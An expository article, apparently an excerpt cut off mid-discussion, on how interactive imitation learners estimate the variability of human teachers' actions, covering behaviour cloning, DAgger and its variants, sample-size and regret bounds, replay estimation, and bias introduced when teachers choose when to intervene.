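# Estimating the Distribution of Human Behaviour in Interactive Imitation Learning

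## What an imitation learner estimates, and how it gathers human samples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying someone who already has it. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and video games, and some researchers also count language models as an example. It is useful because showing a robot how to grasp an object is often simple, while designing a numerical reward that would teach it the same grasp by trial and error is often hard, as Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

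*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, defines interactive imitation learning by the presence of a teacher who gives feedback during training and can watch its effect as training continues. The learner is the system, and the teacher is either the person whose behaviour it copies or a program that stands in for that person.

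People are hard to imitate because their behaviour varies. A driver takes the same bend slightly differently from one day to the next, different drivers have different habits, and all of them sometimes make mistakes. An imitation learner that has seen a few of these turns has only a sample of human behaviour, and it must use that sample to estimate the distribution that produced it.

### The teacher as a probability distribution

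A state is the situation in which the teacher or the learner picks an action. For a driving system, the state might consist of the camera image, the speed and the positions of nearby cars, and the action might be a steering angle. The horizon H is the number of actions in one attempt at the task. A demonstration is a recording of a teacher doing the whole task, stored as a sequence of H states with the action taken in each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s).

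The teacher also has a policy in this sense. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as π_E(a | s), with E for expert, and stresses that the learner has no access to its inner workings. The learner can only watch the teacher act or ask what he or she would do in a given state. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, the distribution puts all its weight on one action, and a single observation reveals it. A human teacher usually spreads the weight over several actions, so each observation is one draw from the distribution. If a driver turns left at a certain junction 70% of the time and right 30%, five recordings of that junction will show only left turns about one time in six, and a learner with only those five has no evidence that the driver ever turns right.

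In practice, a learner rarely has more than one recorded action for any exact state, because two camera images are almost never identical. It therefore has to combine actions recorded in similar states. The learner may also have less information than the teacher did. For example, it may have only a single forward camera, while the driver could look over a shoulder.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. It splits N demonstrations of H steps into N × H separate pairs of state and action, then uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the teacher's action from the state. What it estimates depends on the loss function. When the actions form a short list, the standard choice is the logarithmic loss, which sums −ln π(a | s) over the recorded pairs and so penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the teacher did. A policy trained with this loss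 aims to match the distribution of the teacher's actions. For example, if the recordings of the junction show seven left turns and three right turns, the loss is smallest for a policy that goes left with probability 0.7.

Other scores capture less of the distribution of human actions. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Santana gives the squared difference between predicted and recorded action as the common choice. The prediction that minimises it is the teacher's average action, which leaves out the spread. A score that only counts mismatches favours the most frequent action. By choosing a loss, an engineer therefore also decides, perhaps unknowingly, how much of the human variation the learner can reproduce.

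The number of pairs also overstates how much information the data contain. The usual likelihood calculation treats the pairs as independent, as Santana points out, but consecutive moments of one drive are very similar. A thousand frames from one lap contain much less information about a driver than one frame from each of a thousand laps.

### How small errors carry the learner into unfamiliar states

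The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning appeared as early as 1988, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of human drivers. A competent driver never strays far from the path, so the recordings could not teach the network what to do once it had strayed.

A learner's actions determine which states it meets next. A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car a little off the teacher's line, where the learner has fewer examples. Its next error is therefore likely to be larger, which takes the car further off. Researchers call the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches covariate shift, and they call the resulting growth in errors compounding errors.

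Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a bound on how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and each of the task's H steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as H²ε. The bound grows with the square of H because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average. If its first mistake instead made every later action wrong, the average would be about 4.9.

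That is a worst case, and many tasks are easier. Foster and colleagues have since shown that the number of demonstrations needed grows more slowly with the horizon than researchers had believed, at least for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss and a learner that can represent the teacher's policy exactly. They still expect the instability seen in practice to be real, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

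Two video-game experiments by Ross and colleagues show this mechanism. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered round a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned from those laps to steer using a shrunken image of the screen. More human laps did not make the learner's kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike, and none contained a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned player would get stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in.

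### DAgger

In response, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the learner reach unfamiliar states through its own actions and collects the teacher's answers there.

1. The teacher performs the task, and behaviour cloning on these demonstrations yields a first policy.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the system stores every state it reaches.
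3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken in it.
4. The newly labelled states join all the earlier ones in a single data set.
5. Supervised learning on the whole set yields the next policy, and the process returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep whichever policy did best on validation. They can let the teacher take some of the actions during step 2, with a probability that falls from round to round. Otherwise, an untrained learner wastes time in states that a better one will never visit. In the Mario game, the player travelled an average of 3,030 units of distance per stage under the best such schedule, against 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. The teacher there was a planner, and its occasional moves probably helped by freeing Mario when he was stuck.

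With enough rounds, the excess cost falls from H²ε to roughly uHε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, u is small because a competent driver corrects the error within a few steps. If nobody can undo the error, u may be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

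The racing game suited the method because it put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. With one lap of about a thousand labelled states per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. An earlier interactive method from the same research group, which blended a series of policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds. This is good evidence that it matters where the samples come from, but almost no evidence about how to handle people who differ, because Ross and colleagues used one human expert and wanted correct steering.

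DAgger changes which states the learner has answers for, but each answer is still a single draw from the teacher's distribution in that state. According to Santana, users of DAgger commonly assume that the teacher and learner are both deterministic, so that every state has one right answer to compare against. A teacher who would have answered differently on another day violates this assumption, and nothing in the data shows it.

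### Spending less of the teacher's time

Labelling every state is tedious, and for robots it is often impossible. A robot may choose many actions each second, and a person who has to say what each should have been, without feeling the machine respond, tends to get some of them wrong. Celemin and colleagues give this as a main reason for the many variants of DAgger. Letting a robot try things in the real world brings other burdens, among which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, include human supervision and resetting equipment.

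One remedy is for the system to hand control to the teacher when a measure of its uncertainty crosses a threshold. SafeDAgger trains a separate classifier to predict whether the learner is about to depart from what the teacher would do. EnsembleDAgger adds a second test. It trains several copies of the policy and hands control to the teacher when their proposed actions differ widely, as they tend to in states unlike any in the data. ThriftyDAgger hands over control when a state is new or when the estimated chance of finishing the task from there is low. Since nobody has to watch all the time, one person can look after several robots. But a person who has been doing something else needs a moment to take in the situation, and the robot may need help sooner than that.

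The alternative is to let the human decide when to take over. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the teacher watches the learner and takes control when it drifts from acceptable behaviour. These periods of teacher control are called interventions, and HG-DAgger adds only them to the training data. Intervention Weighted Regression, a later method, also keeps the periods in which the human let the learner continue, on the assumption that its behaviour was good enough to reinforce. It gives the interventions extra weight because they are usually few. Celemin and colleagues see safety as the chief advantage of human control, since an attentive person is always ready to step in. However, that person must watch constantly. Gao and colleagues warn that reducing help too far, so that a robot lacks assistance it needs, can undermine both safety and task completion.

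These schemes alter the sample from which human behaviour is estimated. A learner that asks for help gathers human actions only where its own measure of doubt is high. If the teacher decides when to intervene, the sample depends on each teacher's tolerance, and a nervous teacher who takes over early and often will supply more of the data than a relaxed one. The basic methods do not correct for this, and only experiments can show how people time their interventions.

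Some human feedback is not a sample of behaviour. Celemin and colleagues describe teachers who reward or punish what the learner has just done, say which of two attempts they prefer, or say how to adjust an action ("a bit slower") without giving the exact action. This feedback is easier to give, and the teacher need not be able to do the task. A learner trained on it learns what people approve of, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

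### What the learner is supposed to copy

A learner trained on human examples may be meant to reproduce one person's behaviour, as when a car learns to drive the way its owner does. It may instead be meant to reproduce the behaviour of a population. A traffic simulator, for instance, needs timid and impatient drivers in the same proportions as on real roads. Or the learner may be meant to perform the task competently, in which case human behaviour matters only as evidence of what works.

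Much of the theory shifts between two aims, predicting the teacher's choices and doing the task well. Foster and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between the teacher's reward and the learner's, without assuming that the teacher is good at the task. A learner with zero regret has matched its teacher's reward, even if that reward is mediocre, and may have done so through different actions. Ross and colleagues separate the true cost of the task from the imitation loss, an observable measure of the learner's disagreement with the teacher. The two are the same if the aim is to predict the teacher's choices. If the aim is to do the task well, researchers have to assume that less disagreement brings better results. Celemin and colleagues state that assumption openly for the whole field, arguing that the real objective often exists only in the teacher's head.

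The assumption is weakest where teachers make mistakes. People controlling a robot overshoot turns, hesitate, and move jerkily because a joystick is imprecise. Santana therefore distinguishes the recorded behaviour from the policy the teacher intended, and observes that a perfect copy of the recording reproduces the jerks. Whether that is a fault depends on the target, since a simulator of real drivers should show their hesitation, while a learner that only needs to get round the corner can treat it as noise.

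Sampling error comes from having few samples, and it shrinks as representative samples are added. Bias is a systematic gap between what the samples show and what the learner should copy, and more samples of the same kind do not remove it. Whether a data set is biased therefore depends on the learner's target. If a project records one driver many times, and that driver brakes later than most people do, the recordings are unbiased for a car meant to imitate that driver but biased for one meant to imitate the driving public. For a car meant to drive competently, whether they are biased depends on whether late braking is dangerous or just unusual. A critic who calls a data set biased needs to name the target before anyone can check the claim.

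### Variation within and between teachers

Once there are several teachers, the spread of recorded actions has two origins, and a standard identity from probability theory separates them. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) applies it to imitation. Let π be the policy of a teacher drawn at random from the group. Then in any state s,

Var(a | s) = E[ Var(a | π, s) ] + Var( E[a | π, s] ).

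The left side is the total variance of the actions that teachers take in that state. The first term on the right is the within-teacher variation, which is how much each teacher's actions vary from occasion to occasion, averaged over teachers. The last term is the between-teacher variation, which is the variance of the teachers' average actions.

Suppose two drivers approach the same obstacle and supply equal numbers of recordings. One steers at −10 degrees on average and passes on the left, the other steers at +10 degrees on average and passes on the right, and each has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The within-teacher term is each driver's own variance, 2² = 4. The drivers' averages each lie 10 degrees from their midpoint, so the between-teacher term is 10² = 100, and the total variance is 104. The overall mean is 0 degrees, which neither driver would choose because it is five of their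 own standard deviations from their average.

A learner trained with squared error on the pooled recordings would still output the average action, 0, and steer toward the obstacle. Averaging the drivers' policies instead of their actions gives a policy that steers near −10 half the time and near +10 the other half. This policy keeps both modes, which are distinct ways of acting that are each common.

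The same two drivers show that an estimate can have a small sampling error and a large bias. Four hundred independent recordings of the left-passing driver estimate that driver's average to within about 0.1 degrees, but they are 10 degrees off the average for both drivers. Recordings of the other driver would reduce this bias, whereas four thousand more of the left-passing driver would not.

The total variance alone cannot show whether the variation is between teachers or within one. A single driver who passed on the left or the right with equal probability, and had the same small wobble each time, would also produce a variance of 104, all of it within-teacher. To tell the cases apart, the learner needs a record of who took each action. In the 2020 paper, each answer is labelled with the teacher who gave it, and the learner estimates a distribution over whole policies, which describes how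 likely each teacher is to answer in a given state and what that teacher would do.

In tests with programs as teachers, the learner separated within-teacher from between-teacher variation well on a simple task but poorly on a much harder one. The paper's measure of variation for discrete actions is entropy, which splits into the same two parts. One pair of teachers consisted of identical programs that chose at random among acceptable moves, so all the variation was within-teacher. In the other pair, each program was fully predictable but the two had different preferences, so all the variation was between teachers. On a five-by-five grid, the learner estimated 0.72 within and 0.00 between for the random pair, and 0.05 within and 0.56 between for the predictable pair. In the harder task, following written directions through photographs of real houses, it estimated 0.26 within and 0.05 between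 for the predictable pair, though none of that pair's variation was within-teacher. It also estimated 0.21 within for a single, fully predictable teacher in that task. Some of the inconsistency it attributed to its teachers probably came from its own failure to master the task.

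## Theory: how many human samples are needed

Take again the driver who turns right at a certain junction 30% of the time, and suppose an engineer wants to estimate that probability from n independent recordings. The share of right turns in the recordings has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. In large samples, about 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To come within a margin d at that confidence, the engineer needs

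n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 recordings. The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it to 2.5 points raises the number to about 1,291. If only one drive in ten passes the junction, collecting 323 recordings takes about 3,230 drives, and these recordings estimate only one probability in one state.

If the engineer knows in advance that the driver always does the same thing at this junction, one recording is enough. Without that knowledge, even a long run of left turns does not rule out a rare right turn. An action with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 299 recordings. More possible actions also require more recordings. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, show that with A possible actions and N samples, the gap between the recorded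 frequencies and the teacher's true probabilities generally shrinks only in proportion to √(A/N).

### Why the number of people matters

The formula assumes that each recording is an independent draw from the distribution the engineer cares about. If the target is the driving public, 323 recordings of one person violate this assumption, even if they are carefully spaced out.

Suppose m teachers, drawn at random from a large population, each supply k independent recordings of the same state, and the engineer averages all of them to estimate the population's average action. Write B for the between-teacher variance and W for the within-teacher variance. Each teacher's own average differs from the population's by an amount with variance B, and averaging over m teachers divides this by m. Each recording then adds a wobble with variance W, and averaging over all mk recordings divides that by mk.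 The variance of the estimate is therefore

B/m + W/(mk).

Only the second term contains k. Extra recordings from the same people cannot reduce the first.

In the steering example from the previous section, the between-teacher variance is 100 and the within-teacher variance is 4. If five teachers give 200 recordings each, the variance of the estimated mean is 100/5 + 4/1,000 = 20.004. If fifty teachers give 20 each, the total is still 1,000 recordings, but the variance falls to 100/50 + 4/1,000 = 2.004. The standard error is about 4.5 degrees of steering with five teachers and 1.4 with fifty. Even one recording from each of the fifty teachers would give a variance of 2.08, so 50 recordings from 50 people are far better here than 1,000 from five. A single recording from a random driver has a variance of 104, so the 1,000 recordings from five teachers estimate the mean only about as precisely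 as five independent recordings would.

Recruiting people costs money, which may justify taking more than one recording from each. If a new teacher costs c times as much as another recording from an existing one, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when the number of recordings per person, k, is about √(cW/B). With c = 100 and the variances above, k is two. If the variances were swapped, so that drivers differed little from each other but varied a lot from day to day, k would be 50.

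This calculation assumes that the teachers are drawn at random from the population. If the teachers are all colleagues of the engineer, they may share habits that the population lacks, and the formula will understate the error. For a car meant to imitate one particular driver, the variance is W/k.

### From one state to a whole task

Over a whole task, the learner has to generalise from the states it has seen to similar ones. Theorists describe how it does this with a policy class, the set of policies it could learn. The larger the class, the more data the learner needs to find the right policy.

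Foster and colleagues analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss in these terms. They assume that the teacher's policy is a member of the class, that the N demonstrations are independent, and that the total reward for one attempt lies between 0 and some maximum R. For a deterministic teacher, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and regret is the teacher's expected reward minus the learner's. The horizon H does not appear. It can still enter through R, if every step offers a reward, or through |Π|, if longer tasks call for more complicated policies.

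A simplified argument gives a bound of the same shape. Suppose the teacher and all the candidate policies are deterministic, and a candidate disagrees with the teacher at least once in a fraction q of demonstrations. A single disagreement eliminates a candidate, so the chance that it survives N demonstrations is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN). With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations have at least a 95% chance of eliminating every candidate for which q exceeds ln(1,000,000/0.05)/1,000, or about 1.7%. Any surviving candidate then behaves exactly as the teacher would in at least 98.3% of attempts and loses at most R in each of the rest.

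The argument also shows how one factor of H can drop out of the classical H²ε bound. If we count attempts that contain any mistake, we don't need to multiply a per-step error rate by the number of steps.

Eliminating candidate policies this way fails when the teacher's behaviour varies. If a driver turns right 30% of the time, no single recording can eliminate a candidate policy that turns right 35% of the time, because both policies produce left and right turns. The learner has to compare frequencies instead, and the error in an estimated frequency shrinks as 1/√N, the same square root as in the one-state formula.

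Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, trace the difference to the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. For two lists of probabilities, it is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss reduces this distance at the rate 1/N for both kinds of teacher, but the same distance can correspond to a much larger difference in behaviour if the teacher's actions vary. If a driver always turns left and a copy turns right 1% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.01. If the driver instead turns right half the time and the copy does so 51% of the time, their behaviour again differs by one percentage point, but the squared distance is about 0.0001, so the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect the difference.

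For a variable teacher, Foster and colleagues accordingly prove a bound whose main term is proportional to

√(σ² × ln(|Π|/δ) / N).

Here σ² measures how much the teacher's variation affects the reward. It is the average squared difference between the expected reward before the teacher chooses an action and the expected reward once the action is known, summed over the steps of the task. A driver who passes an obstacle on either side with equal success adds nothing to σ², while a driver who sometimes turns into a dead end adds a lot. If σ² is zero, the main term vanishes and regret again falls as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. Human variation that is only a matter of style therefore need not slow down a learner judged by results. A traffic simulator that has to reproduce the style does not benefit, because it must still estimate how often people choose each action.

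Halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations at the 1/N rate and four times as many at the 1/√N rate. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, so that R = H, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows in proportion to the horizon H for a deterministic teacher and, at worst, to H² for a variable one. Foster and colleagues show that the number grows in proportion to H for variable teachers too if no single action can change the expected remaining reward by much.

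### Could a better method avoid the square root?

An upper bound on one method's error does not rule out a better method, so Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound. They construct a task with three states, two actions and only two candidate policies for the learner to choose between. For every learning method, there is a version of this task in which, with probability at least one in eight, regret is at least a constant times √(σ²/N). The bound holds even if the method can query the teacher during training. Since the task is so small, the difficulty must come from the teacher's randomness rather than from the complexity of a neural network.

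Cao and Xie find the same rates when the learner sees rounded actions. Many robot-control models divide continuous movements into bins so that they can predict them as a language model predicts words. If rounding moves an action by up to e, no method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations can guarantee regret below the order of H(1/N + e) for a deterministic teacher, or H(1/√N + e) for a variable one. The second result allows the teacher to be suboptimal at the task, so it suits human teachers. The teacher in that proof ignores the state, so the difficulty again comes only from randomness. The two errors add, so finer bins cannot make up for too few demonstrations.

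Letting the learner practise in the environment does not remove the need for demonstrations either. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies learners that have a fixed set of demonstrations and can try actions without seeing rewards. Such a learner still needs on the order of v/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of a variable teacher's reward, where v is the variance of the teacher's total reward. Practice teaches the learner how the environment responds, but not what the teacher tends to do.

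A 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues appears to contradict all this. It proves that a learner can achieve regret of about SH²/N, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the teacher varies. S is the number of states, which must be finite, and the learner treats each state separately. It plays each action with the frequency it had in the recordings, and can do anything in states it has never seen. However, the bound is on regret averaged over many possible data sets. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the teacher picks the good one 70% of the time. A learner that copies the frequency from 100 recordings will typically be off by 4.6 percentage points, but it is too high about as often as too low. The gap therefore averages to zero over many repetitions, even though there is usually a gap in any one of them. Foster and colleagues point out that the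 fast rate cannot hold with even constant probability, and they regard it as an artefact of having a short list of states. An engineer who collects one data set and trains one robot should plan for the slower rate.

The evidence that these bounds describe real training is favourable but narrow. Foster and colleagues trained learners on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled so that the maximum did not depend on the length of the task. As the theory predicts, regret did not increase significantly with the horizon in either task. It did increase in a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the correct order, probably because longer sequences need a more complicated policy. The teachers were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, so the policy class was certain to contain the teacher's policy, which cannot be guaranteed when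 the teacher is a person.

The theorems also fit human data imperfectly because N in all of them counts independent demonstrations of a single policy. If the target is a population and five people give 200 demonstrations each, the demonstrations form five clusters and, by the formula for teachers and samples, the effective N may be closer to five than to 1,000. Even if every demonstration came from a different person, a driver who passes the first obstacle on the left will probably pass the second on the left too. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce that link, so the policy class would no longer contain the behaviour the learner is trying to copy.

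### Replaying recorded actions in a simulator

Part of the sampling error in demonstrations comes from the environment rather than the teacher. For example, two drives by the same perfectly consistent driver will differ because the traffic differs. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner with a simulator can average out this part of the error without any more human effort.

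They compare behaviour cloning with moment matching, which have different weaknesses. Moment matching is a family of methods in which the learner practises in the simulator until the states it visits and the actions it takes resemble those in the demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning has trouble with a task that puts the teacher in one of many states at random, where the teacher always takes the same action. A small set of demonstrations will miss some of these states, so the clone has no data showing how to act in them. A moment-matching learner can find in the simulator that the teacher's usual action leads back to states that the demonstrations cover.

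Moment matching can go wrong when the teacher's one habitual action leads to either of two states with equal probability. In a finite set of demonstrations, the split will rarely be exactly even. If the second state appears more often, the learner may treat this sampling accident as part of the teacher's behaviour and try to reproduce it by taking an action there that the teacher never took.

Replay estimation combines the two methods:

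1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train a policy on the first half by behaviour cloning, and estimate in which states it can be trusted to act as the teacher would.
3. Run this policy many times in the simulator. Give each part of a run full weight as long as every state so far has been one where the policy is reliable, and less weight after it enters doubtful ones.
4. Fill in the remainder from the second half of the demonstrations.
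5. Use moment matching to find a policy that fits the combined estimate.

In the task with two equally likely states, the simulated runs would bring the recorded split close to even, and the learner would gain little from using a new action.

Ignoring constants and the number of states, the worst-case regret with N demonstrations is H²/N for behaviour cloning, H/√N for moment matching, and the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N for replay estimation. The table gives the values for H = 100, where regret can be at most 100.

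| Demonstrations (N) | Behaviour cloning | Moment matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

At 10,000 demonstrations, behaviour cloning and moment matching have the same error, and replay estimation has a tenth of it. At 100, replay estimation has no advantage over moment matching. These figures are orders of magnitude, not predictions for any actual robot. The H² for behaviour cloning is larger than the figure Foster and colleagues obtain because it applies when the learner has to learn a separate rule for each step.

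The gain at the 1/N rate depends on a consistent teacher, because replaying a recorded action is safe if the teacher would always take that action in that state. Rajaraman and colleagues introduced an early form of the method in 2020 and proved the H^1.5/N bound for deterministic teachers only. If a driver sometimes turns right at a junction but turns left in all five recordings, a thousand replays will all turn left. The simulator removes the randomness of the environment but not that of the person. It must also be accurate, and a simulator of city traffic already contains a model of how people drive.

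### What interaction saves

DAgger's classical guarantee replaces H²ε with uHε, where u is the largest loss that a promptly corrected mistake can cause, but it assumes a given error rate ε. Whether interaction saves human effort also depends on how many samples it takes to reduce ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) show that, in the worst case, a learner that may query a deterministic teacher during N attempts still has regret on the order of SH²/N, the same as behaviour cloning. Their proof uses a task with a state that earns no reward and that even the teacher cannot leave, so u can be as large as H.

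In driving and most other practical tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) therefore repeats the analysis for tasks in which u is limited. A learner that can query the teacher then achieves regret of about uSH/N, while any learner restricted to a fixed set of demonstrations has a worst-case regret of about SH²/N. With H = 100 and u = 2, the second is fifty times the first. This was the first proof that interaction reduces the number of samples needed, rather than only improving one particular method. The proof applies only to deterministic teachers.

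The advantage of interactive methods also applies to learners that need separate information about every state at every step. Almost all practical systems instead use one neural network for the whole task, so what the network learns at one step helps it at others. Foster and colleagues show that the advantage largely disappears with this sharing. If the policy class contains the teacher's policy, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss has regret proportional to H/N for a deterministic teacher. No interactive method can improve on that for every policy class, even in tasks where a mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. They prove a corresponding result for variable teachers at the 1/√N rate.

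They still describe tasks in which interaction helps for other reasons. In one, the teacher makes two decisions. The first follows a very complicated random pattern, and the second is a simple correction. A learner with only demonstrations has to master the first decision, which can take arbitrarily many samples. With DAgger, the learner can get the first decision wrong, ask what the teacher would do next, and match the teacher's reward after a handful of attempts. This saves samples only when the goal is to perform well, since the learner never learns the distribution of the teacher's first decisions. A learner can make a related saving by modelling the value the teacher could expect from each action instead of the teacher's policy, but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) finds that this saving requires interaction.

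In another task, a single answer from the teacher in one particular state would reveal which of two policies the teacher follows. The teacher never visits that state, so demonstrations do not include it, and DAgger has no reason to go there. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks can finish in a few attempts. Foster and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived, but the examples do show that the benefit of a query depends on which state the learner asks about.

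The most practical objection to the no-advantage result concerns how it counts samples. Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, so a teacher labelling all 1,000 states of a learner's attempt counts as one sample, as does a demonstration of 1,000 steps. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their method, STAGGER, a version of DAgger, the teacher labels one randomly chosen state from each attempt, and the learner updates its policy before the next. The learner can use each label immediately, whereas labels for a whole attempt arrive together and describe what an outdated policy did.

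With M labelled states, STAGGER's regret is at most about uH × ln|Π|/M. Li and Zhang assume that a requested label costs C times as much as one recorded action in a demonstration, with C at least 1. On the same budget, behaviour cloning's regret bound is about RH × ln|Π|/(CM), so interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. Suppose H and R are both 100, u is 2 and the class has a million policies. Leaving out constants and the allowance for confidence, STAGGER's bound with 10,000 labelled states is about 0.28. If a recorded action costs as much as a label, the same budget pays for 100 demonstrations, and behaviour cloning's bound is about 13.8. The bounds are equal when a label costs fifty times as much as a recorded action.

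Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps. On several of them, STAGGER matched or outperformed behaviour cloning while using half as many labelled states, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The teachers were pretrained networks that always gave the same answer for a given state. A human teacher would need time to understand each isolated state, which raises C, and might not answer consistently. Li and Zhang note that correcting a short stretch of behaviour may take a human less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but their cost model does not cover this.

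They also propose a hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, that starts from existing demonstrations. It discards every policy that disagrees with any recorded action, then queries the teacher to choose among the rest. They prove that it does not do much worse than either source of data alone, and they construct a task in which it needs fewer samples than either. The elimination step assumes that the teacher is deterministic. If a driver turned left seven times and right three times in the same state, the method would discard every deterministic policy, because each one disagrees with at least three of the recorded actions.

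The clearest theoretical savings from querying a teacher, shown by Rajaraman and colleagues in 2021 and by Li and Zhang, both depend on a teacher who never varies. For teachers who do vary, the lower bound by Foster and colleagues applies to interactive and non-interactive learners alike, but it counts whole attempts, and Li and Zhang's analysis leaves open whether labelling single states would help there too. Almost all of these results also assume that the learner could represent the teacher's policy given enough data. Li and Zhang's earlier paper, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), drops that assumption and uses a bound with two parts. One part shrinks as the teacher answers more queries. The other is the disagreement between the teacher and the best policy in the learner's class, which stays the same size however many queries the teacher answers.

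## Theory: errors that more samples do not remove

Suppose an engineer estimates a driver's average steering angle at one point on a road from n independent recordings, but something in the way of collecting them pushes the average 3 degrees too high. The usual measure of the total error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n.

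If the steering varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the variance is 100 and the error is 9 + 100/n. With 10 recordings the error is 19, with 100 it is 10, and with 10,000 it is 9.01. An unbiased sample reaches an error of 9 with about 11 recordings, so no number of these biased recordings gives a lower error than about 11 unbiased ones.

With 10,000 recordings, the usual 95% interval extends only 0.2 degrees to either side of the wrong answer. Testing the learner on held-out recordings won't expose the problem, because they have the same bias as the rest.

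*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. In May 2021, its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official count. In April, its weekly estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Estimates from a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, were close to the official counts.

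Their analysis splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

N is the population size, n is the number of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. With 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and σ near 0.5, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points. In interactive imitation learning, ρ is the correlation between what a teacher would do and whether the system records it. Letting teachers decide when to take over can make this correlation far larger than 0.01.

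### Takeovers select which human actions the learner sees

Suppose a half-trained robot drifts left whenever it approaches a certain obstacle, while its teacher is equally likely to want to pass on the left or the right each time. The teacher intervenes only when they want to pass on the right, because the robot is already going left. A thousand approaches therefore yield about 500 interventions, all of them to the right. From interventions alone, HG-DAgger would learn that the teacher always passes on the right, even after ten thousand approaches.

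Intervention Weighted Regression does somewhat better. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced the method, which uses one parameter to balance the interventions against the approaches on which the teacher did nothing. Equal weights would happen to restore the even split here. But the method gives interventions more weight, on the grounds that they mark the bottlenecks where a robot is most likely to fail. If each intervention counts double, the learner estimates that the teacher passes on the right two-thirds of the time. The robot also drove the left passes itself, and the teacher tolerated them but might have driven them differently.

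Statisticians have a standard correction for selective recording, which Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out for machine learning. Each recorded example receives the weight

w = Pr(recorded) / Pr(recorded | this example),

so examples that had little chance of entering the data count for more. Suppose the robot now drifts right on some approaches, and the teacher takes over 80% of the time when intending to go right but only 20% of the time when intending to go left. Out of 1,000 approaches, the system records about 400 right turns and 100 left turns, which suggests a teacher who goes right 80% of the time. Leaving out the numerator, which is the same for every example, each right turn gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each left turn a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted totals are 500 and 500, as they should be.

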